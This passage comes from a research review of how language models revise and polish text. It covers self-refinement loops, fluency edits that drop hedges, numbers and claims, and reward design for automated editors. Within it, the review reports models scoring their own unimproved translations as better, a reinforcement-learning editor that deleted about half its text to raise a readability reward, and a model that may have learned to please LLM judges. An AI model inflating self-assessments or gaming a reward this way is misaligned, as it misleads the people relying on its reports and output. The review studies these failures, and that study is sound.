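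An article with a high authenticity rating can still exaggerate. The paper's sample article states that data on a blockchain "cannot be tampered with", but the original abstract mentions only secure data connectivity and management. The editor model receives the article and the reader's notes but not the abstract, so it cannot spot the difference.

*Uniandes at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Arias-Russi, Cohen-Solano and Manrique, 2025) describes a system built for a competition to rewrite English paragraphs for learners at level A2 (elementary) or B1 (intermediate) on the standard European scale. A writer agent simplifies the paragraph, and an evaluator agent compares each version with the original. The evaluator checks names, numbers and dates first, then overall meaning, and then reading level. If a version fails, the writer makes small edits based on the evaluator's comments, for at most five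 or ten rounds depending on the set-up.

The system came fourth. Its best set-up for hitting the target reading level used Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. It scored 0.985 out of 1 on that measure and 0.823 on MeaningBERT, a model that estimates how much meaning a rewrite preserves. A set-up with an open model as writer scored higher on MeaningBERT (0.847) but lower on reading level (0.851). Arias-Russi and colleagues give no scores for the first version alone, so how much the loop added is unknown. The evaluator also uses MeaningBERT to decide when a text is good enough, so a good final score is partly a sign that the loop worked as designed, and weaker evidence that readers would find the meaning intact.

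### A rephrasing pass on long reports

*FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest gain, in the setting closest to everyday use of a second pass. Its system collects web sources in a folder of notes, then uses them to write a long report section by section. The reports covered more with more rounds of research, but became dense and technical. Readability peaked at 51.93 after five rounds and fell to 51.66 after ten. The researchers then added a pass to the ten-round reports that told the model to reduce jargon, define terms and add context and examples, without changing the core ideas. Readability rose to 51.92, and the other quality scores changed by less than 0.2 points.

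These scores compare each report with a reference report on the same question, and 50 means the two are equally good. The pass raised readability from about 7% to about 8% above the reference. The test covered ten questions, used an LLM judge and included no estimate of chance variation, so this change of 0.26 points could easily be noise. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pass recovered the lost readability, but the loss was just as small.

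In a separate test, writing the whole report in one go instead of section by section lowered readability from 51.26 to 46.46, a change about eighteen times as large as the effect of the rephrasing pass. A strong draft may leave little for a general instruction to improve.

Models that reason at length before answering could revise a text as they reason, but they seem to do little of this by default. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score on a writing benchmark only from 78.2 to 79.1, while its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 24.6 to 73.9. On the writing tasks, the reasoning was mostly planning, with little checking or backtracking. The smaller Qwen3-8B's writing score rose from 71.8 to 83.8 after training on examples that contained explicit revision, followed by reinforcement learning. LLM judges provided both the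 training reward and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce what such judges score highly.

### Do judges favour polished or self-written text?

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's opinion of its own revisions can be trusted. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. In each of ten rounds, they listed their errors and rewrote the translations. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, down to a minimum of −25. A graduate student then scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds.

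The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three, though the models' scores for their own translations rose. At the start, GPT-4 scored its translations 8.1 points higher than the student did, and after ten rounds the gap was 14.6 points. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points.

One sentence from the study is about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, describing four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both the student and GPT-4 scored it −11. Two rewrites changed "at this point" to "presently", "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "he added" to "he elaborated". The student still scored the translation −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

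The procedure exaggerates this effect. The loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's own scores could only go up. The study also relied on one human rater and on models that are now old. But many writing systems use the same rule to decide when to accept a revision, so they have the same problem. Xu and colleagues also report that self-refinement made the texts more fluent and understandable, so the models' higher scores partly reflected a real improvement, but the models also scored it as a gain in accuracy.

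Later work found that models also favour their own text when they act as separate judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output to some degree. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Qwen models also tended to favour one another.

However, a judge that prefers its own answer may be right if that answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that try to separate bias from real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model that got a hard question wrong is likely to be uncertain when it judges the answers too, and may pick its own wrong answer by chance. The paper therefore measures only how much more often a judge picks its own poor answer than an equally poor one from another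 model of similar ability.

A model's preference for its own text also explains less about second-pass results than it might seem to. In Self-Refine, GPT-4 wrote both the draft and the rewrite, so this preference alone would not favour either. Results are more likely to be skewed when one model rewrites another's draft and then judges both versions, or when the judge has a different bias, such as the preference for longer answers that earlier studies found in LLM judges.

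The peer-review study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues shows that how confident a paper sounds can strongly affect a judge. Six models reviewed the more and less confident rewrites of each paper. Each model gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of papers and only the cautious one for 3%.

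Ordinary polish made little difference. The same study compared versions written in the style of native and non-native speakers. Both were grammatical, but the native-style versions had a richer vocabulary and more varied sentences. Reviewers praised the presentation of these versions more often, but no reviewer's overall scores showed a significant preference.

Most of the confidence effect came from a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them. The cautious versions added far more hedges than a normal fluency pass would add or remove. Even so, a reviser that optimises for an LLM judge's approval has a reason to delete "may" and "suggests", whether or not the evidence justifies it. If a claim's certainty is part of its content, though, the judges were partly responding to a difference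 in content.

### Blind comparisons by people

Self-Refine found that human readers, not just models, preferred rewrites to drafts. People compared the two on 150 examples per task, without knowing which was which, and chose the version that better followed the instruction. In dialogue, they preferred the rewrite 48% of the time and the draft 20%, with no preference in the rest. In sentiment reversal, they preferred the rewrite 75% of the time and the draft 21%. In another test, people preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of its unrefined attempts at the same task, which suggests that revision does more than give the model extra attempts.

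This is good evidence that people liked the results of revision, although the judges were the paper's own authors and had an interest in the outcome. Blinding removes a model's preference for its own text, but people still respond to style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English sounds non-native.

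A stricter test would measure understanding instead of preference. Some readers would get the draft, others would get the rewrite, and both groups would answer questions about the content. None of the systems described here has been tested this way. Arias-Russi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Agrawal and Carpuat that used comprehension questions to evaluate text simplification. Even the strongest systems produced simplified paragraphs that left some of the questions unanswerable.

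## How one fluency edit can change meaning

When a language model revises a draft and returns the whole text, it generates every word again, including the ones it keeps. Because the draft is in the prompt, its words are very likely to be repeated, and models copy accurately most of the time. But a model instructed to improve the style has to change some of those words, and each change can alter or remove a number, name, hedge or qualifier.

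Small error rates add up over a long text. Suppose a reviser has a 99% chance of keeping each claim intact, and errors are independent. In a report with 100 claims, it would damage one on average, and the chance of keeping all 100 intact would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it rewrote only ten claims and ordinary software copied the rest, that chance would be about 90%.

Models tend to replace unusual phrases with common ones because they are more likely to produce wording that was common in their training text. This does no harm if the original phrase was merely awkward, but it may change the meaning if the writer chose the phrase to express something unusual.

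In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Normally a model picks at random among several likely tokens. When the researchers made it always take the most likely token, the rewrites changed the certainty of the original more often, mostly by making it stronger. This suggests that models tend to drop hedges, because removing the randomness should have reduced the losses if they were only random slips.

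### Four kinds of content error

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, compared 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS with 91,953 rewrites by 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models. The abstracts date from 2009 to 2018, before people used such models to write papers. The study's main purpose was to test software that detects AI-written text, but it also examined how rewriting affected the content. Two people read 80 of the rewrites, by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, beside the originals and noted recurring changes. Some of the 11 patterns they found are mainly stylistic, such as moving the conclusion to the front. Those that affect content fall into four groups:

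| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped detail | A number, name, method or example disappears | The method name "Amino acid-coded mass tagging" is missing |
| Altered claim | The claim stays but its meaning changes | A finding about Eurasians becomes one about "Europeans and East Asians" |
| Added background | The rewrite supplies material that the original lacks | "The hippocampus" becomes "the hippocampus, a brain region critical for learning and memory" |
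| Changed certainty | A claim becomes stronger or weaker | The word "weakly", which described an increase, is missing |

Some of these errors are more harmful than others. The phrase about the hippocampus is true and would help a general reader, although it counts as an unsupported addition. Another rewrite described a titration, a laboratory measurement procedure, that the original never mentioned, which could mislead someone trying to repeat the experiment. Omitting "weakly" changes the reported size of an effect more than its certainty, but it still makes the finding seem stronger than the researchers reported.

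Nakajima and Mizuno also compared all the rewrites with their originals automatically. For each model version, the average embedding similarity was between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 0.11 for pairs of unrelated abstracts. Despite this high similarity, the rewrites kept an average of 75% to 90% of numerals, depending on the model version, and 70% to 87% of capitalised terms, a rough stand-in for names.

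The numeral figures are somewhat inflated because an abstract with no numerals counted as 100% retained, and about a third had none. Without those abstracts, retention was roughly 63% to 86%. However, the program required an exact match, so it counted a change from 0.37 to 37% as a loss. Newer versions were not consistently better. Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, kept the most numerals, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept the fewest capitalised terms.

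These figures probably overstate how much a fluency pass would lose. Each model first compressed the abstract into bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract without seeing the original again. It could not recover anything the bullet points left out, and it had gaps to fill. The study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of error than to their frequency. The two readers did not estimate error rates, and of the four kinds in the table, only dropped details appeared in both readers' notes.

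### How often certainty changes

A rewrite makes a claim stronger when it rules out something the original allowed. In an example from Kaliutau, a mineral sample with 1.49% water fits "roughly 1.5 percent" but not "exactly 1.5 percent".

Belem and colleagues measured how often such changes happen. Five models, most of them small or inexpensive, paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Another model then judged which version expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. The share of paraphrases in which certainty changed ranged from 37.5% for gpt-5.4-nano to 64% for Llama 3.3. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. When the researchers asked for the finding as The New York Times might report it, the highest rate was 75%. The rewrites by the two models with the highest rates had features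 of science journalism, including stronger verbs such as "discovered".

The exact percentages depend on the smallest difference that is counted. In a check with 129 people, participants agreed only weakly about which sentence sounded more certain, though the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. Such disagreement would not by itself explain why the changes lean towards more certainty. Human writers also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings are stated more strongly as they pass through the media.

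Longer documents lose both details and hedges when models rewrite them. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked phrases in clinical documents that pair a medical condition or finding with a cue to its certainty, such as "possible pneumonia", and had three models rewrite the documents in plain language for patients. The rewrites kept only 33% to 48% of the conditions and findings. Of those, 34% to 39% kept their original level of certainty, 43% to 45% became definite statements, and 1% to 2% became less certain. Over a third of the marked cues were plain denials such as "no evidence of", so the results don't concern hedges alone.

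Gemini 2.5 Flash can apparently recognise a hedge when asked about it and still drop it while working on something else, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the models' main difficulty. When Du and colleagues showed it a short passage and asked how certain the passage was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. Its patient-friendly rewrites preserved the level in only 39% of the cases where the condition survived. Explicitly telling it to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised this to 46%.

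### Student essays about self-driving cars

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared revisions by models with revisions by the original writers. They used essays that 86 university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece, received feedback from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same first drafts to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked for five kinds of edit:

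| Edit | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

In the main experiment, the models also received the expert's feedback. The researchers ran the edits without it as well.

The names of the edits are a little misleading. The "minimal" instruction asks for a full rewrite and limits only the length, so its results don't show what happens when someone asks for as few changes as possible. The grammar instruction is closer to a fluency pass, but it doesn't explicitly tell the model to leave the content alone.

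The researchers converted every essay into an embedding and plotted how far each revision moved it. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region of the plot that no student essay had occupied. In the general revisions, gpt-5-mini moved the essays furthest and Claude moved them least.

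The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. On a scale from 0 (identical word frequencies) to 1 (no words in common), the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude's averaged 0.48 for general revisions and 0.57 for "minimal" ones. In general revisions by the three models, pronouns fell by 40% to 60% and adjectives rose by 57% to 90%, while the students usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more positive and negative words, so the essays sounded more emotional as well as more formal. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may push models towards whatever persuades most readers, but they did not test this.

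The clearest change of meaning comes from one of Claude's grammar edits. The student had written two sentences about the gradual introduction of self-driving cars, with no obvious grammatical errors. Claude made these changes:

| Student's draft | Claude's grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The transition "would cause lingering tension" | It "would cause tension" | Drops a detail |
| – | The transition would "last until production costs are reduced" | Adds a claim |
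| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the comparison |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Removes a hedge |
| – | This holds "until we can implement them efficiently" | Adds a condition |

The student argued that the advantages were no greater than the disadvantages, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude reversed the comparison, writing that the disadvantages are no greater than the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. The new phrase is a familiar one, and Claude may have defaulted to it while replacing the informal words "perks" and "cons". This would fit the model's general tendency to choose likely wording, although one example cannot establish the cause.

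The additions may instead come from the expert's feedback, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that sees such comments may act on them even when asked only to fix grammar. The embedding results support this. Without feedback, the grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding model. With feedback, the shift roughly tripled, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. A grammar pass on its own therefore seems much safer than the paper's headline results suggest. In an automated system, the equivalent mistake would be to leave a critic's notes about content in the prompt for the final polish.

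### Does a shift in embedding space show a change in meaning?

An embedding reflects style as well as meaning, so making a chatty essay formal will shift its embedding even if its claims stay the same. Reversing one claim may hardly shift it at all. The students revised in response to feedback on their arguments, so they had reason to change the content, yet their essays' embeddings shifted less than those of the models' versions. Much of the models' larger shift may therefore be stylistic. The shared direction of the shift also fits this explanation, because essays on both sides of the debate would shift the same way if they all became more formal.

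The changes in vocabulary, pronouns and emotional words could also come from style alone, so they don't establish that meaning changed. The side-by-side passages can show this for individual essays. Besides Claude's grammar edit, they include an introduction that listed four arguments against self-driving cars. gpt-5-mini's general revision left little of these except an admission that the technology was imperfect. In an appendix, gpt-5-mini expanded an essay that opens with a car accident involving people on their way to meet the writer. The expanded version adds the writer's memory of "how ordinary that trip felt", although the writer wasn't on the trip. But the researchers selected the passages for the main comparison and did not count how many of the 86 essays had altered claims.

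The paper's other direct evidence is an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. A control group of 45 wrote alone, and the other 55 could use gpt-4o-mini as much as they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than in the control group. Style is less likely to explain this difference because the classification is based on the position an essay takes rather than its distance in embedding space. However, these people wrote with the model from the start instead of asking it to polish a finished draft. They also chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

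Abdulhai and colleagues show that a single edit can reverse a claim, even when the instruction is only about grammar. Their results don't show how often this happens.

### The same content in a more uniform style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, report more reassuringly that models keep the core content while making writing more uniform. Their three studies cover more than 880,000 texts. Most of these are stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts that the researchers used to track how writing changed after the release of ChatGPT, and were not part of a rewriting experiment.

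In the controlled test of uniformity, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. All three models have long been superseded. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread. They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%. When Llama 3 rephrased the stories, for example, the variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045. In one exception, it rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

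A fall in variance means that the texts became more alike, not that each became simpler, which fits the pull towards common wording. Rewriting also removed some information about the writers. Software that guessed traits such as age, personality or political affiliation from a text scored about six points lower out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure after rewriting, though still better than chance.

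The finding that core content survived is based on embedding similarity, with 87% of the scores comparing a text with its rewrite above 0.95. In an example from Sourati and colleagues, a story's narrator struggles against leather straps that hold the wrists and ankles to a wooden chair. Asked to make the passage more concise, GPT-3.5 kept the straps, the chair and the struggle but left out the leather, the wood, the wrists and the ankles. The scene is the same, so it is reasonable to say that the core content survived, but the rewrite lost several atomic claims.

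The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both rely heavily on embeddings, but Sourati and colleagues ask whether a rewrite stays close to its original, while Abdulhai and colleagues ask whether it moves further than a human revision would. A rewrite can do both, since an essay about self-driving cars keeps its topic even if one sentence now favours them. The rewritten PNAS abstracts had high average similarity to the originals but were missing many numerals and names. Such a rewrite may be good enough for someone who wants to know what a text is about, but someone who plans to cite a figure from it needs to check the individual claims.

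### Larger edits lose more, but not evenly

If each change to the draft carries some risk, larger edits should do more damage. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested this for social signals, such as how hostile or polite a message sounds. Their results show that a rewrite can preserve some kinds of information much better than others, but they did not measure facts, so their figures cannot predict how many claims a pass will damage.

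The researchers took tweets, online comments, requests and short reactions to news that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. They asked four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to polish the messages while keeping the meaning. Separate models trained on human writing then estimated each quality in the original and polished messages. Retention is the accuracy of these estimates on the polished messages as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals, and it can exceed 100% if polishing makes a quality easier to detect. As a control, they also translated every message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it.

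| Method | Original tokens changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained | Irony retained | Topic retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing by Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% | 99% |
| Translation and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Polishing by Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 101% | 98% |

Across 14 combinations of method and instruction, the toxicity signal fell by about 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8 for every additional 10% of tokens changed. The signal for intensity of emotion fell by 2.5 points, and those for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic each fell by less than one point, so checking only the topic would have missed nearly all of the loss.

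The choice of words to change seems to matter as well as the number. At a drop of 9.7 points for every 10% of tokens changed, translation, which changed 21%, should have lowered toxicity by about 20 points, but it lowered it by only 8. Llama's polishing lowered it by 58 points, when the same calculation predicts about 35. These comparisons are rough because the edit sizes in the table are averages over several kinds of message. Llama treated the words that carried the hostility as faults of style, removing profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and intensifiers, such as "very", from 65%. It removed first-person pronouns from only 5%.

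An edit that changes the tone of a sentence can also remove a claim. In one example, a commenter predicted that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama changed this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which removed both the insult and the claim that a drunk person would be responsible.

Readers cannot fully undo the loss by learning how polished text sounds. When Chen and Chen retrained a reading model on messages polished by Llama, the model recovered only 39% of the missing toxicity signal. Polishing had made messages that differed in hostility nearly identical, which left too little to tell them apart. Facts can disappear in the same way. If a reviser writes "causes" whether the draft had "may cause" or "causes", nobody can tell from the rewrite which it was.

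Agents may remove hedges and qualifiers for the same reason they remove profanity, since style guides often treat both as clutter. The social study does not test this directly, but hedged diagnoses often became definite in the clinical rewrites, which is consistent with this explanation.

Narrower instructions help mainly by reducing the number of changes. In the social study, models asked to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation changed 3% to 6% of tokens. The researchers also asked models to polish a message while preserving its exact tone and emotional intensity. One model ignored the request. When a model followed it, the message kept its tone because the model changed almost nothing.

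## Length and conflicts between revision goals

A reviser usually tries to make a text clearer, and often shorter, while keeping its claims complete and accurate. Changing the length affects the other goals, because a shorter text has less room for claims and a longer one needs extra material.

### What shortening and lengthening do to claims

A reviser can raise a text's readability score by deleting a caveat. Take this invented sentence:

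> The new filter removed most of the lead from tap water, although its makers tested it only with cold water and for less than two weeks.

One possible rewrite stops after "tap water" and omits the caveat. Another ends its first sentence there and moves the caveat into a second sentence that begins "Its makers tested it only with cold water".

| Version | Words | Flesch Reading Ease | Claims kept |
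|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 26 | 69.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Caveat deleted | 11 | 88.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Caveat in its own sentence | 25 | 85.9 | 3 of 3 |

A system that picks the version with the highest score would delete the caveat, and readers might then assume the filter works on hot water and lasts for years. Splitting the sentence instead gains 16 of the 18 points without removing any information.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) compared more and less heavily qualified rewrites by the same models. Human readers found GPT-6 Astra's more qualified versions harder to read and less coherent, and thought their authors less certain, although the versions also differed in other ways. Most of the added qualifications were redundant, so a reviser could have removed them with little loss of meaning. Two AI reviewers nevertheless gave the qualified versions higher scores, which fell when the researchers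 removed only the qualifications. The AI reviewers in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead gave hedged papers lower scores, so an LLM judge may lead a reviser to add or remove qualifications.

Asking a model to be brief can also change the content. In *Beyond Truncation* (2026), the instruction "Be concise" shortened the answers of three open models by 36% to 50%. These were first answers rather than rewrites, but the models wrote different answers with less content instead of only leaving out repetition. The paper also tests a method that omits individual spans when an entailment check allows it. Most of these omissions harmed the answer even though automatic measures approved them. A revised method that took more account of the surrounding text reduced the harm about sixfold.

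Shorter texts can also be denser. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human-written texts with rewrites by language models. The more a rewrite shortened the original, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise. Readers may still finish sooner. For example, if a rewrite is 40% shorter and each word takes 10% longer to read, the total reading time falls by 34%.

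Lengthening a text risks adding unsupported claims. In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024) had people shorten and expand passages that averaged 211 words. The shortened versions averaged 166 words and the expanded ones 378. An entailment model, which scored how well the original and revised versions supported each other, gave the shortened versions 1.00 in both directions. This suggests that people can cut a fifth of a passage without losing much, though such scores can miss small omissions. The expanded versions still supported everything in the originals, but the originals supported the expanded versions less well, at 0.92. The added text apparently included some claims that the originals did not support, although the guidelines had told the writers to add relevant information without making up facts.

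### An editor that learned to delete

*RLDE*, from November 2026, shows what can happen when a system learns to revise by maximising a score. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. At each step it can leave a sentence alone or insert, delete or replace a short span of at most five tokens. BART-base, a small older language model, supplies any new words. After each edit, the system compares the paragraph with the version just before that edit and calculates:

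reward = 0.40 × readability gain + 0.35 × fluency gain + 0.25 × grammar gain − 2.0 × meaning penalty − 1.5 × length penalty

The readability gain is the change in Flesch Reading Ease, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The fluency gain is the fall in perplexity, which measures how unexpected the words are to another language model, GPT-2. A set of rules scores the grammar. The penalties are:

meaning penalty = max(0, 0.85 − embedding similarity)

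length penalty = max(0, 0.80 − length ratio)

Each penalty stays at zero until its value drops below the threshold. An ablation removed the meaning penalty:

| | Full reward | No meaning penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in Flesch Reading Ease | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| Length ratio | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Meaning retained (embedding similarity) | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Corrections that succeeded | 56.2% | 18.5% |

Without the penalty, the editor deleted almost half of the text and earned a better readability score for it.

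The length penalty could do little to prevent this. One deletion removes at most five tokens, so in a paragraph of more than 25 tokens it always leaves over 80% of the text. The penalty compares each version with the previous one, not with the original draft, so many small deletions can add up without triggering it. Small deletions should often avoid the meaning penalty for the same reason, so it is unclear why that penalty made such a difference. In one of the paper's examples, deleting "very" incurs a meaning penalty of 0.01, which suggests that the working system was stricter than the published formula.

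The formula also trades readability against meaning. If the rescaling divides Flesch scores by 100, a 10-point gain adds 0.04 to the reward. A fall in similarity to 0.83 subtracts the same amount, while a fall that stops above 0.85 subtracts nothing. Removing a hedge hardly changes embedding similarity, so deleting a short caveat could still increase the full reward. The length penalty never applies to padding.

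Human ratings suggest that small edits protected meaning. Three annotators rated revisions of 200 paragraphs from student essays on a five-point scale. RLDE scored 4.9 for preserving meaning and 4.5 for fluency, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4.5 and 4.8. The annotators judged 12.4% of RLDE's edits unnecessary, compared with 22.1% of GPT-4's.

### Faithful, complete and concise summaries

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, built a reviser that pursues three goals together. They define each as a percentage:

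- faithfulness = factually correct sentences ÷ all sentences in the summary
- completeness = key facts in the summary ÷ all key facts in the source
- conciseness = sentences that contain a key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

Suppose a four-sentence summary covers six of a document's ten key facts, and one sentence contains two of those facts and a wrong date. Deleting that sentence raises faithfulness from 75% to 100% but lowers completeness from 60% to 40%. Correcting the date also raises faithfulness to 100% and keeps both facts.

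ReFeed starts with a detector, a language model that marks sentences with factual errors, marks sentences with no key facts, and lists the key facts missing from the summary. The reviser then receives the source, the summary and this feedback. It reasons about the three goals together, and can reject feedback that looks wrong or undo a change that harms another goal. The reviser is Llama-3.1-8B, which Yun and colleagues trained on about 7,700 examples of such reasoning by a larger model, QwQ-32B. They kept an example only if the revised summary had no detected factual errors and improved on all three measures.

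They compared ReFeed with simpler pipelines that used the same base model without the special training. Three postgraduate students checked the results for 15% of the test documents:

| Version | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries before revision | 77.4 | 42.8 | 80.6 |
| One goal per pass, new conversation each time | 77.3 | 45.8 | 84.5 |
| One goal per pass, same conversation | 77.8 | 50.8 | 79.3 |
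| All goals in one pass | 84.5 | 52.0 | 81.1 |
| ReFeed | 87.3 | 54.2 | 88.7 |

When each goal had a new conversation, the passes improved conciseness but left faithfulness unchanged. In a single conversation, they added more key facts, but conciseness fell by 1.3 points (the paper reports a gain of 2.4, which is inconsistent with its own scores). Giving all the feedback at once helped faithfulness most, and ReFeed did best on every measure. The students agreed only moderately about factual errors, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

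The order of separate passes matters because a later pass can undo an earlier one. In an automatic test with new conversations, completeness reached 63.2 when it was the last goal and 55.3 when conciseness was last. ReFeed's completeness varied by only 0.5 points across orders of feedback.

Automatic scoring also showed that revising for only one goal can lower completeness. A pass for conciseness raised the conciseness score from 76.4 to 86.3 but lowered completeness from 46.4 to 44.2. Two earlier methods for correcting facts, DCR and ACUEval, raised faithfulness by about three points but lowered completeness by 3.6 and 2.6 points, respectively. However, asking only for the missing key facts improved all three scores. Their average was 73.8, slightly above the 73.2 from revising for all goals in one pass.

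The definitions help explain this result. Faithfulness is the percentage of sentences that are correct, and conciseness is the percentage that contain at least one key fact, however wordy they are. Adding a correct sentence with a new key fact therefore raises completeness and usually raises the other two scores as well, even though the summary gets longer and every original error remains.

### When the reviser knows exactly what is wrong

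ReFeed's detector can make mistakes, so a poor revision may be the fault of the feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed this uncertainty. In their September study, ordinary software checked each text against fixed rules and told the model about every remaining violation. Nineteen models had up to eight revisions to meet three types of constraint, with 480 cases of each:

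- **Exact length:** the text must have an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, and keep three to five specified words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** specified words must appear, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence.
- **Compositional:** the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length range.

On average, models met the exact-length constraints in 42.2% of cases, the lexical ones in 47.3% and the compositional ones in 77.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases overall, while Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, succeeded in 17.4%. The next table shows the percentage of exact-length cases that selected models had solved after each number of revisions.

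| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 30.0 |

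The strongest models here date from mid-2026 and already have successors. They could hit an exact word count almost every time if allowed more than one revision. With only one, each of them would have missed it in more than half of cases. An approximate limit would be easier to meet.

Size alone does not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better than the larger Qwen3 32B. The first drafts do not explain them either, since Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three similar-sized or larger models when all four revised the same drafts. The models also responded differently to the same request. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when the feedback asked for between 10 words fewer and 20 words more.

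In many failed runs, the model got stuck and returned an exact copy of an earlier version. This happened in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of lexical ones and 90% of compositional ones. Jiang and colleagues then removed the earlier versions and feedback from the prompt in some stuck exact-length runs, leaving only the current text and its faults. Llama 3.1 8B produced a new version on the next attempt 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5 points. On the other types of constraint, removing the history sometimes made models more likely to repeat an earlier version.

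Even a successful run may have damaged the content. The software checked for a few words from the original task but not for meaning, so a model could reach the right length by dropping a claim or inventing one.

### From one pass mark to separate scores

Training a model to rewrite text requires some way to combine several goals. For RewriteLM, Shu and colleagues scored each output 1 if it met every condition and 0 otherwise. The rewrite had to differ enough from the original, and each had to entail the other with a score of at least 0.7. A shortened text could be at most 60% of the original length, and an expanded text had to be at least 200%. They then trained a reward model to distinguish passing outputs from failing ones, and used it to train the rewriting model.

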